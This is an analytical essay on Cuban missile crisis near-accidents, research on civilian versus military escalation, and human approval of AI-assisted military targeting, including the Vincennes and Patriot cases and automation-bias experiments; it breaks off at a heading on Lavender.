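Taylor told his colleagues that Kennedy was "seized with the idea of trading Turkish for Cuban missiles" and seemed to be alone in favouring it. This was unfair to Gilpatric and McNamara, who had both raised the idea earlier. Still, the settlement depended heavily on Kennedy's willingness to offer a trade when most of his advisers opposed it.

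### The two U-2s of 27 October

Fidel Castro, the Cuban leader, had announced that his forces would fire on American aircraft. General Isa Pliyev, who commanded Soviet forces in Cuba, reported that he would use his air defences if the Americans attacked Soviet installations, according to *As Seen by the US*, from JFK: The Last Speech. The U-2, an unarmed reconnaissance plane, did not meet that condition. Soviet officers later said that when radar picked it up, Pliyev's deputy, General Stepan Grechko, could not reach him and ordered a battery to fire. General Leonid Garbuz, another senior officer, agreed to the order. The officers feared that the plane would return home with photographs of their positions just before an American attack.

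Soviet officers in Cuba had an American U-2 shot down on 27 October 1962 without Khrushchev's approval, and Rodion Malinovsky, the Soviet defence minister, afterwards told them that they had acted too hastily. Some of Kennedy's advisers assumed that Moscow had deliberately escalated the crisis, while Khrushchev wrote to Castro on 28 October as though Cubans had fired the missile. If Kennedy had bombed the missile site, he would have been retaliating for a decision that Khrushchev had not made.

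The other U-2 took off from Alaska to collect radioactive particles from Soviet nuclear tests. According to Vanity Fair, such flights were routine for its pilot, Captain Charles Maultsby, and did not usually go near the Soviet Union. Maultsby was navigating by the stars, but the northern lights obscured them, and he flew over eastern Siberia by mistake. Soviet fighters tried to intercept him, and American F-102 fighters took off to protect him.

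Because of the alert, the F-102s carried nuclear air-to-air missiles. Their pilots could fire them at their own discretion, according to the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation's list of nuclear mishaps, which draws largely on Scott Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* (1993). The two sides' fighters never met, and Maultsby glided back to Alaska after running out of fuel. McNamara heard that Maultsby's plane was missing at about 1.40 that afternoon and hurried out to tell Rusk. About twenty minutes later an officer reported that the U-2 over Cuba was overdue. Khrushchev complained to Kennedy the next day that Soviet forces could have mistaken Maultsby's stray plane for a nuclear bomber.

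### A test launch and an open radio message

At four in the morning on 26 October, the air force launched an Atlas intercontinental missile over the Pacific from Vandenberg Air Force Base in California. The missile carried no nuclear warhead, and the test had been scheduled before the crisis. But as part of the alert, the air force had fitted nuclear warheads to nine other missiles at the base. The Independent reported that Sagan, an American political scientist, had found that nobody in the responsible organisations had considered how Soviet intelligence might interpret a launch from there.

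Kennedy did not know about the test launch. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Six Close Calls During the Cuban Missile Crisis* argues that the Soviet Union would probably have noticed the warheads and could have mistaken the launch for an attack. This argument is speculative. Arms Control Wonk's *Organizations, Accidents, and Nuclear Weapons* (2010) points out that the Soviet Union had no early-warning satellites in 1962, and there is no public evidence that it detected the launch at the time.

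Officials did notice the risk of another launch. U. Alexis Johnson, a senior State Department official, objected to firing a Thor-Delta rocket from Florida on 24 October because it would head towards the Soviet Union at a sensitive moment. The Pentagon postponed the launch, according to the National Security Archive, but the rocket flew on 27 October, probably the most dangerous day of the crisis.

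On 24 October Strategic Air Command moved, with Washington's approval, to its second-highest level of readiness. General Thomas Power, the head of the command, then told his subordinates how serious the situation was and urged them to avoid mistakes, in an uncoded radio message that the Soviets could have heard. Raymond Garthoff, who worked at the State Department during the crisis, later criticised Power for doing this without his superiors' permission. But the command often sent alert messages uncoded, so it is less clear how far Power departed from normal practice. The broadcast may have strengthened Kennedy's threat or frightened Soviet commanders, and Kennedy had not chosen to take that risk.

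### Submarine B-59

Four Soviet submarines were on their way to Cuba, and Washington did not know that each carried one nuclear torpedo. On 23 October Kennedy forbade the navy to force submarines to the surface with depth charges. After speaking to McNamara, he allowed it to signal them with practice charges, which were loud but unlikely to damage a submarine. The navy sent other countries a notice explaining the signal, but Soviet submariners later said they had never received it.

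On the night of 27 October, American ships and aircraft surrounded one of the submarines, B-59, as it surfaced to charge its batteries. The National Security Archive (2022) has published the only known public account by Vasily Arkhipov, a senior officer on board, given in 1997. He described searchlights, aircraft 20 to 30 metres overhead and more than 300 shells fired past the submarine. He said the captain, Valentin Savitsky, could have believed he was under attack and ordered an emergency dive. He did not mention the nuclear torpedo or his own part in calming Savitsky.

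Ryurik Ketov, who commanded one of the other submarines, gave a more alarming account in 2012. He said Savitsky did order the crew to dive and prepare the nuclear torpedo, but a signalman and his equipment were blocking the ladder. Arkhipov realised that the Americans were signalling and called Savitsky back, and the order never reached the torpedo officer. Vadim Orlov, a radio intelligence officer who was below deck on B-59, also said Savitsky had called for the torpedo, but placed the outburst earlier, while the submarine was still under water.

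Neither Ketov nor Orlov described a formal vote, although Arms Control Wonk repeats the popular story that three officers voted on whether to fire and Arkhipov cast the vote against. The testimony makes it fairly likely that Savitsky considered using the torpedo, but all of it was given more than thirty years later, and Savitsky had died without giving a public account. There is also no agreement on what permission the submarine commanders needed.

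A story about American missile crews on Okinawa has weaker support. John Bordne, a former airman, says in *The Okinawa missiles of October* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists) that his crew received a mistaken launch order on 28 October and that their officer refused to act on it until he could check it. Other veterans of the missile force have disputed this, and no public document confirms it.

### Pliyev and the short-range nuclear weapons

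American intelligence never detected the Soviet nuclear warheads in Cuba, which were on the island from 4 October until 1 December 1962, according to the National Security Archive's *CIA map, “Reconnaissance Objectives in Cuba”* (2022). Some belonged to the missiles aimed at the United States. Others were for use against an invasion. Malinovsky ordered these home in a telegram of 20 November, which listed six bombs, 12 warheads for Luna short-range rockets and 80 for cruise missiles. The Joint Chiefs had recommended preparing an invasion without knowing about these 98 weapons, although Wheeler said on 27 October that he was afraid there were nuclear weapons on the island.

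Historians disagree about whether Pliyev ever had permission to use the short-range weapons on his own judgement. General Anatoly Gribkov, who helped plan the Soviet deployment, said in 1992 that Khrushchev had given Pliyev this permission orally in the summer of 1962, but only for use if American troops landed and Pliyev could not reach Moscow. The General Staff drafted a written version in September, but Malinovsky did not sign it. Sceptics regard the unsigned draft as evidence that Pliyev never had the authority.

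If Pliyev did have authority to use nuclear weapons without orders from Moscow, Moscow withdrew it on 22 October. That night Malinovsky's *Telegram TROSTNIK to PAVLOV* (1962), which uses the two men's code names, ordered Pliyev to prepare to repel a landing with all his forces except "the weapons of Statsenko's" and "all Beloborodov's cargo". General Igor Statsenko commanded the longer-range missiles, and Colonel Nikolai Beloborodov was responsible for the nuclear warheads. On 27 October Malinovsky told Pliyev that he was "prohibited from using nuclear weapons" of any kind without orders from Moscow. The telegram explicitly named the cruise missiles, Luna rockets and aircraft.

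Khrushchev's government kept formal authority over nuclear weapons during the crisis, but Soviet officers in Cuba decided on their own to shoot down a U-2. Nobody knows whether the government's control over the nuclear weapons would have held during an invasion. Soviet units would have been under air attack, possibly without communications, and as far as historians know the warheads had no coded locks.

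The incidents had different causes, but in most of them the highest leaders were missing some essential fact:

| Event | Who decided | Whether leaders knew | What prevented escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blockade | Kennedy | Yes | Khrushchev turned ships back; McNamara restricted boarding |
| U-2 shot down over Cuba | Soviet generals in Cuba | Not beforehand | Kennedy did not retaliate at once |
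| U-2 over Siberia | Nobody; the pilot got lost | Only once he was missing | The opposing fighters never met |
| Vandenberg test | Air force, on an existing schedule | Kennedy did not | No known Soviet reaction |
| Uncoded alert message | Power | They knew of the alert, but had not ordered the broadcast | No known Soviet reaction |
| Confrontation with B-59 | US Navy, under rules Kennedy approved; Savitsky on board | They knew of the pursuit, but not the torpedo | Arkhipov probably calmed Savitsky |

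### Restraint and the hazards of an alert

The Council on Foreign Relations ranks Kennedy's handling of the crisis among the best decisions in American foreign policy. The case for this view is that the blockade gave both leaders time to correct mistakes. Soviet commanders could treat a stray plane as an accident because the United States was not yet bombing Cuba. Invading troops might also have faced nuclear weapons that the invasion's planners did not know were in Cuba.

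Sagan accepts that leaders tried to be careful but doubts that they could see most of the danger. In *The Limits of Safety* he compares two theories of how organisations manage dangerous technology. According to the first, organisations can be extremely reliable if they give priority to safety, provide back-ups and learn from their mistakes. According to the second, which the sociologist Charles Perrow called *normal accident* theory, some systems are so complicated and react so fast that small failures combine in ways nobody foresaw. Sagan concluded that the detailed record fits the second theory better, although the absence of an accidental nuclear war appears to support the first.

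On the night of 25 October, a guard at an air force base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, apparently a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm at bases across the region. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring triggered the wrong alarm, the one ordering nuclear-armed fighters to take off. The alert made this fault much more dangerous, because commanders had told the pilots there would be no practice alarms during it, so the pilots believed that war had begun. An officer drove onto the runway and stopped them.

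Three days later, American air defence command received a report that a missile from Cuba was about to hit Tampa, Florida. Officers learned the warning was false when nothing exploded. Radar operators had been running a test tape that simulated an attack from Cuba just as a satellite came over the horizon. The air force had hurriedly turned the radar towards Cuba to provide extra warning, so in this case an added safeguard created a new way for the warning system to fail.

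Sagan also found that organisations learn poorly from such incidents because the people involved have reasons to hide them. The B-59 case, which became public after he wrote, fits this finding well. The submarine commanders' draft report to Moscow in December 1962 did not mention the incident, and they tried to keep it secret for almost forty years.

Sagan's critics can reply that someone stopped each mistake, as should happen in a reliable organisation. Several incidents were also many steps from war. The fighters at Volk Field, for example, were defending American airspace and could not have reached the Soviet Union. But Arkhipov was on B-59 partly by chance, since he was aboard only one of the brigade's four submarines, so it is hard to count his presence as a safeguard.

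The peaceful outcome cannot settle the dispute. If there had been ten independent incidents, each with a 2 per cent chance of leading to war, the chance that at least one would do so would have been 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18 per cent. If each chance had been one in a thousand, the total would have been about 1 per cent. In both cases, peace would have been much more likely than war.

The crisis also doesn't show what would have happened if generals had managed it. The Joint Chiefs urged an attack that Kennedy rejected, but nobody knows how Khrushchev would have responded to it. Civilian leaders on both sides had also helped create the crisis. Khrushchev sent the missiles to Cuba, and Bernstein points out in the 1980 article *Cuban Missile Crisis* that Kennedy was partly responsible for the Jupiter missiles in Turkey.

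Bernstein also found that the documents then available did not show what Kennedy would have done if Khrushchev had refused his terms. In 1987 Rusk disclosed that Kennedy had prepared a way for the United Nations to propose a public trade of the missiles, which he could accept. Rusk's recollection suggests that Kennedy, who never had to choose, would have made another concession before attacking.

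## Whether civilians escalate less than soldiers

In the Cuban missile crisis, a civilian president rejected the attack his generals recommended. One crisis is not enough to tell whether civilians are usually more cautious, so political scientists have compared more cases. Some have studied the advice officers and civilians gave American presidents. Others have compared politicians who served in the armed forces with those who did not, or military governments with civilian ones.

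Most of the statistical studies count *militarised disputes*, in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another. A dispute may involve only a few warning shots at a fishing boat or grow into a world war. Researchers usually ask which state started a dispute, and less often which state escalated it. A government that seldom starts disputes may still use a great deal of force in the ones it enters.

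### Advice to presidents in the Cold War

The best-known study of military advice is Betts's *Soldiers, Statesmen, and Cold War Crises* (1977). He examined twenty American decisions about whether to intervene abroad and ten about whether to escalate, in crises including Korea, Berlin, Cuba and Vietnam.

Betts found that senior officers were on the whole no keener to intervene than the president's civilian advisers. The officers also disagreed with one another. In 1954, when Vietnamese communist forces were besieging a French garrison at Dien Bien Phu, Admiral Arthur Radford, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, favoured American air strikes. General Matthew Ridgway, the head of the army, argued strongly against intervening. Officers differed from civilians mainly after the United States had committed itself, when officers usually wanted to use more force and to use it sooner. Presidents were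 also more willing to take military advice against using force than advice in favour of it.

These cases suggest that officers prefer decisive force but are not eager to start wars. It can be hard to tell a preference for decisive force from opposition to a war, because officers sometimes argue against a war by asking for more force. An officer who says that an intervention would need a quarter of a million troops may be describing a sensible plan, or he may be hoping that the president will drop the idea.

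Advice is also weak evidence of what an officer would do in the president's place. A general who recommends bombing and expects the president to refuse takes much less risk than a president who orders it. Betts studied only thirty decisions, all by one government, and he had to judge for himself whose position was more aggressive.

### Veterans in American governments

To examine whether military service changes how politicians use force, Gelpi and Feaver (2002), in *Speak Softly and Carry a Big Stick?*, compared the share of veterans in the executive branch and Congress with American involvement in militarised disputes from 1816 to 1992. With more veterans in office, the United States was less likely to start a dispute, but it used more force once a dispute had begun.

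The same two political scientists developed the argument in *Choosing Your Battles* (2004), using surveys of officers and civilian leaders. Civilians who had never served were more willing to use force than officers or civilian veterans. They were also more willing to fight for purposes such as protecting human rights, and to apply force in small steps. Officers preferred to reserve force for traditional threats and use it decisively. When asked how many American deaths would be acceptable to stop Iraq from obtaining weapons of mass destruction, officers gave an average answer of about 6,000 and civilian leaders about 19,000, although a few very large answers can pull such averages up.

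The finding about disputes has two possible explanations. Veterans may stay out of more minor disputes, or they may use more force in the same dispute. Suppose a government with few veterans starts ten disputes in a decade, and one becomes a major war. A government full of veterans might avoid five of the minor disputes and start the other five, including the one that becomes a major war. The share of disputes that become major wars would double, from one in ten to one in five, even though the veterans used no more force in any dispute. The surveys make the second explanation plausible, since veterans tended to share the officers' opinions, but a count of disputes cannot easily separate the two.

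The effect of having veterans in government is also hard to separate from the effect of the period. The share of veterans in Washington rises after a large war and falls as that generation retires, so a government full of veterans usually also has voters who remember a large war. Statistical controls can help, but one country's history contains only a few such rises and falls. Responsible Statecraft (2020) adds that veterans do not all think alike, and that service is only one influence on a politician's opinions.

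Veterans in Congress are civilians, so the study cannot show what happens when serving officers make the decisions. It does weaken the assumption that civilians are naturally more reluctant to fight than soldiers. If veterans and officers use more force once fighting starts, political supervision would matter most during a war, when generals usually ask for less of it.

### Officers whom nobody can dismiss

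All the evidence so far comes from a country where officers expect civilians to stay in charge. In a survey that Feaver and Gelpi describe in *Hagel and the Veteran Effect*, 93 per cent of senior American officers agreed that civilian control was "absolutely safe and secure in the United States", compared with only 59 per cent of civilian leaders. The caution that Betts found might be typical of soldiers everywhere or a result of civilian control.

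In *Are Soldiers Less War-Prone than Statesmen?*, Sechser (2004) tested these explanations against each other. If combat makes soldiers cautious, officers should be cautious whoever governs. But if officers have reasons to promote the use of force, and hold back mainly because civilian leaders can punish them for a botched operation, then states without strong civilian control should start more conflicts. Sechser's results fit the second explanation, as states under military government were significantly more likely to start militarised conflicts than states under civilian control.

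Sechser concluded that armed forces without civilian oversight may lack the caution that American officers often show. If he is right, the caution of American generals doesn't count against civilian control, because civilian control helped to produce it. An officer who expects to answer for a failure may decide not to propose a dangerous plan, so the political leader never sees it. Defenders of civilian control usually describe a different mechanism, in which the leader notices the plan and stops it.

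However, Sechser compared states, and those with strong civilian control differ from the others in many other ways. Most democracies have strong civilian control, and democracies seldom fight one another. A difference between two groups of states also does not show that the average general is more aggressive than the average politician. Military governments might start more conflicts because they are insecure or because their countries have more enemies, even if a civilian cabinet would make the same choices in their position.

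### Juntas, strongmen, bosses and machines

Comparing dictatorships with one another removes the difference between dictatorship and democracy. Weeks (2012), in *Strongmen and Straw Men*, sorted dictatorships by whether soldiers or civilians led them, and by whether anyone inside the government could hold the leader to account:

| | Colleagues can punish or remove the leader | Nobody can restrain the leader |
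|---|---|---|
| Civilian rule | Machine | Boss |
| Military rule | Junta | Strongman |

The Soviet Union under Khrushchev is an example of a machine. His Communist Party colleagues removed him in 1964, and his handling of Cuba was among their complaints. The Argentine officers who seized the Falkland Islands in 1982 were a junta. Saddam Hussein, a civilian who ruled Iraq largely alone, was a boss, and General Idi Amin of Uganda was a strongman.

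Weeks argued that both distinctions affect the chance of conflict. A leader who might lose office over a failed war has a reason to avoid one. But how much his colleagues restrain him depends on their view of war, and she expected party officials to be more sceptical of force than the officers who keep a junta in power. Leaders whom nobody can remove are free to take risks, and the struggle for such power tends to favour violent and ambitious men. She therefore expected strongmen to start the most disputes, followed by bosses, then juntas, then machines.

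Her results broadly bore this out. Civilian dictatorships with powerful elites were no more belligerent overall than democracies. This finding counts against the view that elections keep the peace, but it helps the case for civilian control, because those governments combined civilian rule with colleagues who could say no to the leader. Her results don't support civilian rule by one unrestrained man, since on this evidence the bosses were more dangerous than the juntas.

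Other scholars found that military dictatorships fight more, but explained it differently. Brian Lai and Dan Slater (2006) argued that military rulers lack a party organisation to keep the population and the elite in line, and start conflicts abroad to win support at home. In their account, it made little difference whether one man or a committee ruled. Alexandre Debs and Hein Goemans (2010) pointed out that military rulers who fall from power often go to prison or die. Such a ruler will resist any concession that might cost him his office, so he is less likely to settle a dispute peacefully. Debs and Goemans found that military dictators were involved in more wars, but did not claim that these dictators started more.

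Only Weeks's explanation depends on what officers believe about force. If insecurity is the cause, an equally insecure civilian would behave the same way. Military governments could then start more conflicts than civilian ones even if soldiers did not prefer attack.

### Countries with dangerous neighbours

A hostile neighbour could produce both military rule and war. A country that disputes its border with a rival needs a large army, and a large army is better able to seize power. The dispute also gives the country something to fight about, whoever governs it.

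A hypothetical example shows how this could mislead a researcher. Suppose a country with a territorial rival starts a dispute in 10 per cent of years and a country without one does so in 2 per cent, whatever its form of government. Suppose also that 60 of 80 military governments have such a rival, but only 20 of 80 civilian ones do. In an average year, the military governments will start a total of about 6.4 disputes (60 × 0.10 + 20 × 0.02) and the civilian governments about 3.2 (20 × 0.10 + 60 × 0.02). Military governments will appear twice as aggressive as civilian ones, although the form of government made no difference.

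Kim (2016), in *Are Military Regimes Really Belligerent?*, found that rule by the military as an institution was more likely to emerge and last in countries facing territorial threats from neighbouring rivals, which was not true of other kinds of dictatorship. He found some evidence that military dictatorships started more disputes than civilian ones run by a party, but only disputes over territory, and the difference disappeared once he accounted for those rivalries. If officers were generally quicker to use force, they should have started more disputes over other matters too.

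Kim repeated the test with several measures of conflict, including one limited to disputes in which a state used force and one counting international crises. He also compared the same pairs of countries over time, so that lasting features of a pair, such as a shared border or an old grievance, could not explain the result. The evidence from these tests tended to suggest that civilian dictatorships were the more belligerent. Across his analysis, dictatorships dominated by a single civilian started the most conflicts and monarchies the fewest.

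His method has a drawback. If military governments keep border disputes alive because a threat justifies their budgets, part of their effect on war comes through those disputes, and controlling for territorial rivalry removes that part from the estimate. Comparing a pair of countries with itself over time avoids some other errors, but it uses only pairs in which something changed, and these may be unusual.

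Kim's results still weaken the statistical case that military rule causes wars. The same problem probably affects Sechser's comparison, because strong armies and weak civilian control may also be most common in countries with enemies nearby. But Kim, like Weeks, found that it matters whether anyone can restrain the leader. A defender of civilian control can conclude that political leaders need colleagues who can stop them. People who object to the American president's sole authority over nuclear weapons make a similar argument.

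### Leaders who served but never fought

The political scientists Michael Horowitz and Allan Stam studied individual leaders rather than governments. As Kim describes it, their 2014 study used a new dataset on the backgrounds of more than 2,500 leaders from 1875 to 2004. Leaders who had served in the armed forces but had never been in combat were the most likely to start an armed conflict.

One possible explanation is that training makes people more confident about using force, while combat makes them more aware of the losses it causes. This would reconcile some of the other results. Officers could be more likely than civilians to think force works, as Weeks assumes, while those who have been in combat are more careful about recommending it. If so, an officer corps will become less cautious during a long peace, as men who have fought retire and men who have only trained replace them.

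Leaders do not take up military careers at random, though. A young man who volunteers may already have more faith in force than one who avoids service, and voters or fellow officers may later choose him for that reason. The political system also affects which veterans become leaders and what they can do in office. A former captain who becomes prime minister must persuade a cabinet and a parliament, while a colonel who takes power in a coup may have neither. The objection about volunteers applies less to the combat finding, because wars and postings partly determine which soldiers fight, but ambitious officers do seek out dangerous assignments.

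The finding does not fit easily with the American one. Gelpi and Feaver found that American governments with more veterans started fewer disputes, while in the wider data one group of veterans started more. The American measure combined people who had fought with people who had not, and it covered a whole political elite instead of one leader. Many of the American veterans had served in large wars, so they may have been more likely than veterans in other countries to have seen combat.

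*Military Experience and Casualty Sensitivity in Elite Discourse* (2025), an article on the American wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, still treats the effect of military experience on political elites as a central puzzle. It examines how elites talk about casualties, which is less direct evidence about decisions to use force than a record of disputes.

### What the public would accept

With no nuclear war since 1945 to study, researchers rely on surveys, games and the behaviour of a few states in crises.

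In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked a representative sample of Americans to imagine a war with Iran. In their scenario, Iran attacked an American aircraft carrier, the United States invaded, and the invasion stalled. Respondents could continue the ground war, in which 20,000 American soldiers would die, or drop a nuclear weapon on the city of Mashhad to force Iran to surrender. The researchers varied the number of Iranian civilians the bomb would kill.

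About 56 per cent preferred the nuclear strike when the number was 100,000, and about 48 per cent did when it was two million. In both versions, nearly 60 per cent said they would approve if the president ordered the strike. The share preferring the bomb fell to about 40 per cent in a version that added a possible diplomatic settlement. Many of its supporters therefore wanted to end the war more than they wanted to use the weapon.

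The survey respondents' answers had no real consequences, and they had to accept that the bomb would end the war. The survey also did not compare civilians with officers, so it bears more narrowly on whether fear of the voters would hold a president back. In a war that was already killing Americans, it might not, and restraint would then have to come from the president's own judgement or from the people around him.

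### Officials playing at nuclear war

Wargame players can more closely resemble the people who would make the real decision. Reid Pauly, in *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (2018), studied declassified records of games in which American officials and officers played out Cold War crises. The players were often unwilling to use nuclear weapons, even against enemies who had none. They worried about retaliation and about their country's reputation.

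These players were more reluctant than the public in the Iran survey, but the two groups faced different questions. The players had hours or days, could invent alternatives and had to defend their choices to colleagues, while the survey respondents chose alone from a short list. The players also belonged to a generation that knew a nuclear war might destroy their own cities. Because teams commonly mixed civilians and officers, the games provide little evidence about whether civilians or officers were more cautious, and better evidence that groups of experts hesitate.

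Some games with civilian players did end in nuclear war. The political scientist Paul Bracken took part in Proud Prophet, a 1983 game in which Caspar Weinberger, the civilian secretary of defense, and General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, secretly made the American side's decisions. In *The Second Nuclear Age* (2012), Bracken wrote that they followed existing American strategy, and that the game ended in a nuclear war that would have killed half a billion people. Existing plans influenced that result more than whether the players were civilians or soldiers.

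In *The Bomb* (2020), the journalist Fred Kaplan describes a war game played late in Barack Obama's presidency by two groups of senior officials, both mostly civilian. In the scenario, Russia invaded a Baltic country and fired a small nuclear weapon at NATO forces. The deputies chose to respond with conventional forces. Their superiors, including cabinet members, chose a nuclear strike on Belarus, which had not taken part in the attack. Kaplan's account relies on interviews, and two runs of one game cannot establish a pattern, but they do show that mostly civilian groups can reach opposite decisions about using nuclear weapons in the same scenario.

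A game also cannot reproduce what a president would feel. Some players may be bolder because no lives are at stake, while others may be more careful because their colleagues are watching and might remember their choices.

### Soldiers in charge of new nuclear arsenals

Sagan and the international relations theorist Kenneth Waltz debated military control of nuclear weapons in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). Waltz expected new nuclear states to behave cautiously under almost any kind of government, because even a leader with very little skill could see that a nuclear war might destroy his country. He doubted that military rulers would be an exception, because he thought that generals dislike uncertainty and that nothing is more uncertain than the course of a nuclear war.

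Sagan replied that armed forces do not always act in their country's interest. Officers spend their careers preparing for war, so they are more likely than civilians to think that one is coming. They may then prefer to fight it before the enemy grows stronger. They also tend to judge a plan by whether it will defeat the enemy, and give less weight to the political consequences. In the early Cold War, several senior American officers favoured a preventive war against the Soviet Union, but Eisenhower rejected the idea. Sagan feared that in new nuclear states with weak civilian control, nobody could overrule officers who wanted such a war.

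The American example is good evidence that some officers held these views, but weaker evidence of what they would have done with a president's responsibility. Some civilians at the time also discussed preventive war. Snyder's and Van Evera's work on 1914 supports Sagan's account of military preferences, although many civilians shared those preferences too. Sechser's result also supports Sagan, but Kim's suggests that the danger may come more from regional conditions than from the generals.

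Pakistan is the obvious case to examine, but it is hard to interpret. Its army has ruled the country for long periods, and its dispute with India over Kashmir is one of the most serious territorial rivalries in the world, so either could explain an aggressive policy. Pakistan did not use nuclear weapons during the roughly nine years that General Pervez Musharraf ruled after his coup in October 1999. But, as with the peaceful end of the Cuban crisis, this does not show that the risk was low.

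Sagan and Waltz argued most about the 1999 clash in which Pakistani troops crossed the line dividing Kashmir and occupied heights near the Indian town of Kargil. India and Pakistan had both tested nuclear weapons the year before. Sagan saw the operation as evidence that the Pakistani army would take risks that a careful government would avoid. Waltz pointed out that the fighting remained limited, as he would have expected between two nuclear powers.

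Musharraf then headed the army under an elected civilian prime minister, Nawaz Sharif. Sharif later said that the generals had not properly informed him of the plan, but Musharraf insisted that they had briefed Sharif and that he had agreed. Their dispute leaves it unclear whether the army started a conflict with a nuclear-armed neighbour without real permission from the civilian who was supposed to control it, or whether he heard the plan in time and let it go ahead.

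## Whether a person who approves a target controls the decision

If Nawaz Sharif is right that his generals never properly explained the Kargil operation, any approval he gave provided little control over it. The same may be true of an officer who approves a target that software helped to find. Witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

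Approval gives someone real control over a strike only if that person has:

- **independent information**, meaning something to check the target against other than the data that produced it;
- **time** to make the check;
- **competence**, including knowledge of what the software does and where it tends to fail;
- **power to refuse** or delay the strike;
- **consequences for error**, so that a careless approval costs the person who gave it something.

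An officer who lacks time, the authority to refuse, or reliable information can seldom make up for it with the others. Even with enough time and full authority to refuse, he will still approve the wrong building if every document he sees repeats the same mistake, as happened with the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. The airliner was climbing on a scheduled route to Dubai, but the ship's crew mistook it for an F-14 fighter descending towards them.

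Writers on automation have drawn opposite lessons from this. In *The Critical Human Element in the Machine Age of Warfare*, Kania (2018) says that Aegis, the ship's radar and fire-control system, wrongly identified the airliner as a fighter and that the crew trusted the system too much. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) say that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and that the crew rejected the identification.

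The findings of the US Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, do not quite fit either account. Aegis tracked the plane and picked up its identification signal, but sailors decided what kind of aircraft it was. The ship's recordings showed the plane climbing and sending a civilian code. But one sailor reported a military code, possibly because his equipment was still set to read signals from the airport the flight had left, which military aircraft also used. Others reported that the plane was descending.

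The data were correct but people misread them, a mistake the equipment made easier. The large screens in front of the captain, Will Rogers, did not display altitude. Sailors read it as a number on a small display and had to work out whether it was rising or falling. Rogers fired about seven minutes after the airliner took off. The captain of a nearby American frigate later wrote that he had judged the same aircraft harmless, so someone under less pressure had access to the correct information.

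Rogers had full authority to hold fire and access to accurate data, but he lacked the time to discover that his crew's reports contradicted the data. The navy punished nobody on the ship, and Rogers later received a medal for his period in command.

### The Patriot incidents of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. In these incidents, the first error came from the Patriot system rather than its operators.

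On 23 March 2003 the computer of a Patriot missile battery classified a British Tornado jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. A British military inquiry found that the criteria for this classification were too broad. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed, and the battery had no working data link to units that might have recognised the plane. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, had no information that contradicted the classification, and accepted it.

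On 2 April a Patriot system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), an officer ordered the launchers made ready, but the battery was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as they were ready and hit an American F/A-18. The officer's order had the effect of a decision to fire, although she had meant only to prepare for one.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes the two incidents as a cascade of human and machine failures. An automated aid made the initial error, and the army, which habitually relied on automatic settings, did not catch it. Kania's complaint about naive trust fits the Patriot crews much better than the crew of the *Vincennes*. But a crew with one radar, one classification and one minute to decide had little basis for distrust, and the people who decided to deploy the battery in that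 condition had more control over the outcome than its operators.

### Experiments on automation bias

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It can lead people to follow wrong advice (an error of commission) or to miss a problem because the machine gave no warning (an error of omission).

Horowitz and Kahn tested how readily people follow advice in a military task. They surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Respondents learned to tell their own country's aircraft from an enemy's by features such as wing and tail shape, and practised five times with feedback. In each of ten rounds, they then had 10 or 7 seconds to identify a partly hidden aircraft. After most answers, they received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer.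 The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser had undergone extensive testing or was still in testing, and whether the advice was correct.

Respondents changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. When the adviser was an AI, the modelled rate was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent for those with a modest amount and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in the technology. People who had failed every practice round changed their answers over 25 per cent of the time after AI advice, compared with 18 per cent for those with a perfect score. But these figures include sensible changes made when the AI was right, so they measure willingness to follow a machine, which is only part of automation bias.

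In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues ran the same test on 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared the results with those of 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The comparison used the easier rounds, in which a careful person could see the right answer. After adjusting for differences such as skill and sex, they estimated that cadets followed wrong AI advice 8.3 per cent of the time and the civilians 18.2 per cent. Cadets were also nearly twice as likely to change their answers for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, while the young civilians barely distinguished between the two.

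This is encouraging for people who think training can make approval meaningful, but the cadets were volunteers on a university course, not officers choosing targets in a war, and the civilians had taken the test three years earlier. The study also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials, which probably overstates their distrust. The number of trials counted is close to the total number of easy rounds with AI advice, so the figure seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with a correct first answer and there was nothing to change.

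Everyone in the experiment could check the advice by looking at the aircraft, which is a larger problem for applying the result to targeting. A reviewer who sees only the file the software used has no such check, however well trained he is. The experiment also could not measure errors of omission, which older laboratory work suggests are common. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick found in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999) that people with a reliable but imperfect aid missed events it failed to signal, which people without the aid usually noticed. They later found that participants made fewer such mistakes when they expected to have to justify their accuracy, which supports including consequences among the conditions for control.

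More reliable software may make the problem worse. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found more automation bias when a system was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. A reviewer who has just seen 200 correct nominations has little reason to expect the next one to be wrong.

### Lavender and the limits on civilian deaths

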